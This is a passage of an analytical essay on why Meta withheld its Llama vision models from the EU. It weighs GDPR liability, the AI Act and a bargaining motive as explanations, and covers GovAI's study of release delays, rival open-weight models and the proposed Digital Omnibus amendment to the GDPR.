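On 19 September 2024, six days before Llama 3.2 came out, companies and researchers published an open letter that Meta had coordinated. RTÉ's *Tech companies warn over EU AI regulation* lists SAP, Ericsson, Spotify and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe among the signatories. They asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" on training AI with European data, according to the text Ericsson published as *Open letter* (2024). They wanted the EU to give the GDPR a "modern interpretation", not repeal it. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that the letter was not meant to challenge the AI Act either.

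A critic in GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* noted that Meta was the only big AI developer to sign, and that the signatories never explained what was inconsistent. They could have cited the DPC, which seemed content with Meta's training plan in May 2024 but in June asked Meta to pause it.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made both complaints that September in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report on why the EU's economy was growing more slowly than America's. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Draghi wrote that "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" hinder innovative companies at every stage. According to ANSA (2024), he criticized the GDPR and the AI Act most sharply. The report's figures on AI are about investment, with American companies receiving 61% of worldwide funding for the main AI start-ups and EU companies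 6%. Those figures are weak evidence about Llama, because a shortage of European start-ups and a shortage of American models in Europe may have different causes.

Later events support the complaint about slow and inconsistent regulators better than the complaint about strict rules. The GDPR's text did not change between June 2024, when Meta paused, and May 2025, when it began training on Europeans' posts. In that time, the European Data Protection Board said how it read the law, and Meta revised its plan. Europeans benefited from the revisions, which included an objection form that worked. But it took nearly a year to establish that a company may, in principle, do what Meta had proposed, and that was a long time to wait.

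### Consent, compliance and the Apple comparison

Privacy groups replied that asking users for consent had always been a lawful option for Meta. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC and noyb likewise said of delayed AI launches in general that developers should build products that respect people's privacy and safety. The European Commission did not comment on Meta's decision, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said all companies were welcome to offer services in Europe if they complied with EU law, according to BTW Media's *Meta pauses EU AI model rollout amid regulatory concerns*.

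Meta answered that AI training needs more data than opt-in could supply, and the Cologne court largely accepted this in 2025. A user who agrees to training on their holiday photos also cannot consent for the other people in them. noyb's argument does show that Meta could have trained on some European posts in 2024, though doing so might still have carried legal risk.

Some critics suspected that large companies withhold products for a different reason, to put pressure on Brussels. The best-known accusation of bad faith was about Apple. On 21 June 2024, less than four weeks before Meta's announcement, Apple said it would probably not bring its new AI features, Apple Intelligence, to the EU that year. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their technology to competitors.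 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, responded at a conference in Brussels, as heise online's *Apple Intelligence* reported. She called Apple's decision an open admission that the features were "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already", according to Cult of Mac's transcript.

Apple said that opening these features to competitors could weaken users' privacy and security. It brought Apple Intelligence to iPhones and iPads in the EU at the end of March 2025, about five months after the American launch and with the Digital Markets Act still in force. Another withheld feature, which shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, was still unavailable in the EU that autumn.

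Vestager's accusation does not fit Meta well. Apple had a dominant product to protect, and the law in question would have made it share. Meta gave Llama away, and keeping it from European developers shielded no Meta business from competition. If Meta had an ulterior motive, it was more likely a political one, to convince regulators and governments that delay had drawbacks.

### Four explanations against the same facts

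Meta's behaviour has at least four possible explanations. Meta may have feared liability under the GDPR. It may have thought the models would serve Europeans badly without European training data. It may have been avoiding the AI Act, even if it gave other reasons in public. Or it may have been bargaining. The table compares each explanation with what Meta did.

| What Meta did | GDPR liability | Lack of European data | Fear of the AI Act | Bargaining |
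|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released text-only models in the EU | Fits, if images carry more risk | Counts against | Counts against | Fits |
| Included the UK | Fits only if regulators matter more than the law's text | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| Let non-EU companies sell products to EU users | Unclear | Counts against | Counts against | Fits |
| Kept the Llama exclusion after May 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
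| Released Muse Glimmer without an exclusion | Fits | Fits | Counts against | Fits |

The lack of European data is the weakest explanation for withholding the models, though it may have been a good reason for Meta to want to train on that data. Meta had not trained its text-only Llama models on EU users' data either, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*, but it still released them in the EU. Its training on British posts was also on hold in July 2024, yet it planned a British release. And if the worry was that Europeans would get a poor product, it makes little sense to let an American company sell them one.

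Fear of the AI Act would explain why Meta included Britain, which has no such law, in the release, but it is hard to reconcile with Meta's other releases. The Act's duties for general-purpose models cover text as well as images, yet Meta released its largest text-only Llama 3.1 model in the EU while withholding much smaller vision models. The text model has 405 billion parameters, and training it took more computing power than the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Meta also released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, days after the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. Muse Glimmer's open-source licence may have lightened them, but Meta had also put the closed Muse Spark on the EU market that April.

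Meta disliked the Act. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. He said that Europe was on the wrong path on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta still had to comply with the Act, and it later released its Muse models in Europe. Its refusal to sign is therefore not evidence of why it had withheld Llama ten months earlier.

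That leaves GDPR liability and bargaining as possible explanations. Fear of liability fits the British release if Meta worried less about the law's wording than about who would apply it. Meta faced one regulator in Britain, but in the EU, the Irish Examiner reported, it feared that authorities in other countries could halt a process that the DPC was handling. Norway is harder to explain, because the GDPR applies there but Meta's licence did not exclude it. A company drafting its licence purely to avoid GDPR liability would have excluded the whole European Economic Area.

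The exclusion's persistence is weaker evidence than it looks. Meta wrote the Llama 4 licence in April 2025, before the DPC's May 2025 statement, so the licence cannot show how Meta reacted to it. Meta left the exclusion in place afterwards, but the statement concerned new training and did not clear models that Meta had already trained. Llama 4's training data included information from Meta's own products and services, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, and some of it may well have concerned Europeans in other people's posts. Meta may also not have bothered to revise the terms of an old model.

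Bargaining fits almost everything in the table, mainly because it predicts so little. A company putting pressure on Brussels might withhold all its models or only the newest, and might relent at any time. There is some direct evidence for bargaining. Zuckerberg and Ek used the withheld models to argue for changing how Europe regulates, and the open letter appeared in the week before Llama 3.2. But a company with a real legal fear would lobby too. According to *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, Meta withdrew generative models in Brazil after the data-protection authority there struck down part of its privacy policy, but either bargaining or legal fear could explain that.

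Most likely, Meta withheld the models because it was unsure how EU regulators would apply the GDPR, and then used the decision for political ends. The decision did not cover Norway, where the GDPR also applies, which suggests that legal risk was not the only reason.

### How often AI models reach Europe late

If European regulation generally discourages AI releases, it should affect other companies too. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

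Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially when models were trained on personal data, and image, audio and video models met more obstacles than text models. These findings match the Llama case. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, though its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period.

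GovAI's comparison with Britain also supports the complaint about regulators more than the complaint about strict rules. Britain and the EU have nearly the same data-protection law, and the researchers attribute the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. Since all four face the same GDPR, the law alone cannot explain the difference. Meta may have had more to fear because it holds huge numbers of Europeans' posts and photos on Facebook and Instagram, and because it publishes model weights that it cannot recall. It may also have been more willing than the others to withhold releases.

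GovAI's method cannot show whether regulation was the real reason, because the researchers relied on public sources, and a company that wanted to put pressure on Brussels would blame regulation in public. The figures also give minor and major models equal weight. Delays to the most capable model at any given time did little harm. The EU had to wait for such a model only once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, and European developers could build on that model from the first day.

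The delays have also become rarer. The researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or UK between January and May 2026. They suggested that American national-security policy might now be the greater barrier, since US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Zuckerberg's complaints had also shifted towards American policy. In an essay published alongside Muse Glimmer that August, he criticised American restrictions for helping foreign laboratories, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

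In a survey by The App Association, a trade group that Apple helps to fund, six in ten small technology companies in the EU and UK said they faced delayed access to frontier models. The group put the average loss at between €94,000 and €322,000 a year per company. These are the companies' own estimates, and GovAI's count of actual releases makes such widespread delays hard to believe. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that nearly 60% of the European companies blamed regulation for delays to their own products, but so did 44% of American ones.

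### What European developers could use instead

Zuckerberg and Ek warned that European organisations would lose access to "the latest open-source technology". Within weeks the warning was clearly overstated. The Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen2-VL, a family of open-weight models that accept images, at the end of August 2024. The French company Mistral followed on 11 September with Pixtral 12B. Europeans could build on both before Llama 3.2 came out. Pixtral and the smaller Qwen2-VL models had the Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than Meta's.

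Alibaba's models and Pixtral were about as good as the models Meta withheld from the EU. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions that involve images, Alibaba's 7B model scored 54%, Pixtral 53% and Meta's 11B model 51%, according to their developers. Among larger models, Alibaba's 72B scored 65% and Meta's 90B scored 60%.

The same was broadly true when Llama 4 arrived in April 2025. The month before, Google had released Gemma 3 and Mistral had released Mistral Small 3.1, both open-weight models that could read images. Neither was close to the size of Llama 4 Maverick, so European companies that wanted to run a very large American model on their own servers did lose something, as did those that had built their software around Llama and had to switch. Nobody seems to have measured these losses, but they were probably modest for most European developers. Meta also lost something, because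 its decision gave those developers a reason to try its competitors.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR. It would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests, Meta's preferred legal basis, to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a paper by the Brussels think tank Bruegel that predates GovAI's count, criticised the Commission for offering no rigorous analysis of what its deregulation would achieve.

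In the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, a compromise text of 15 April 2026 omitted the clause. Agence Europe's headline was *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The clause was still missing in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By October it was back, renumbered as Article 88bis, and on 21 October the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position.

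The Council's version keeps more of the present law than its critics suggest. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, and that people could object whatever legal basis a company used. Training sets could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

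In *AI* (2026), noyb called the clause a "digital expropriation" and argued that it would make AI companies' interests prevail automatically. That goes further than the text Cornelißen describes, which keeps the balancing test. But noyb has a point about how the test might work in practice, because a regulator will find it harder to conclude that people's rights outweigh AI training once the law names it as a legitimate interest. noyb also observed that the Council's main safeguards repeat duties companies already have.

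Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany reportedly objected to other parts of the package, including its protection of trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. The camps in the European Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission.

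A separate part of the omnibus, on the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as described in *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn to apply the Act. This part of the omnibus does not address the dispute over training data.

Article 88bis would change little for Meta in the short run, because the company already trains on Europeans' public posts under the current GDPR. The clause would mainly protect Meta against a later court ruling that legitimate interests were never a sufficient legal basis for that training.
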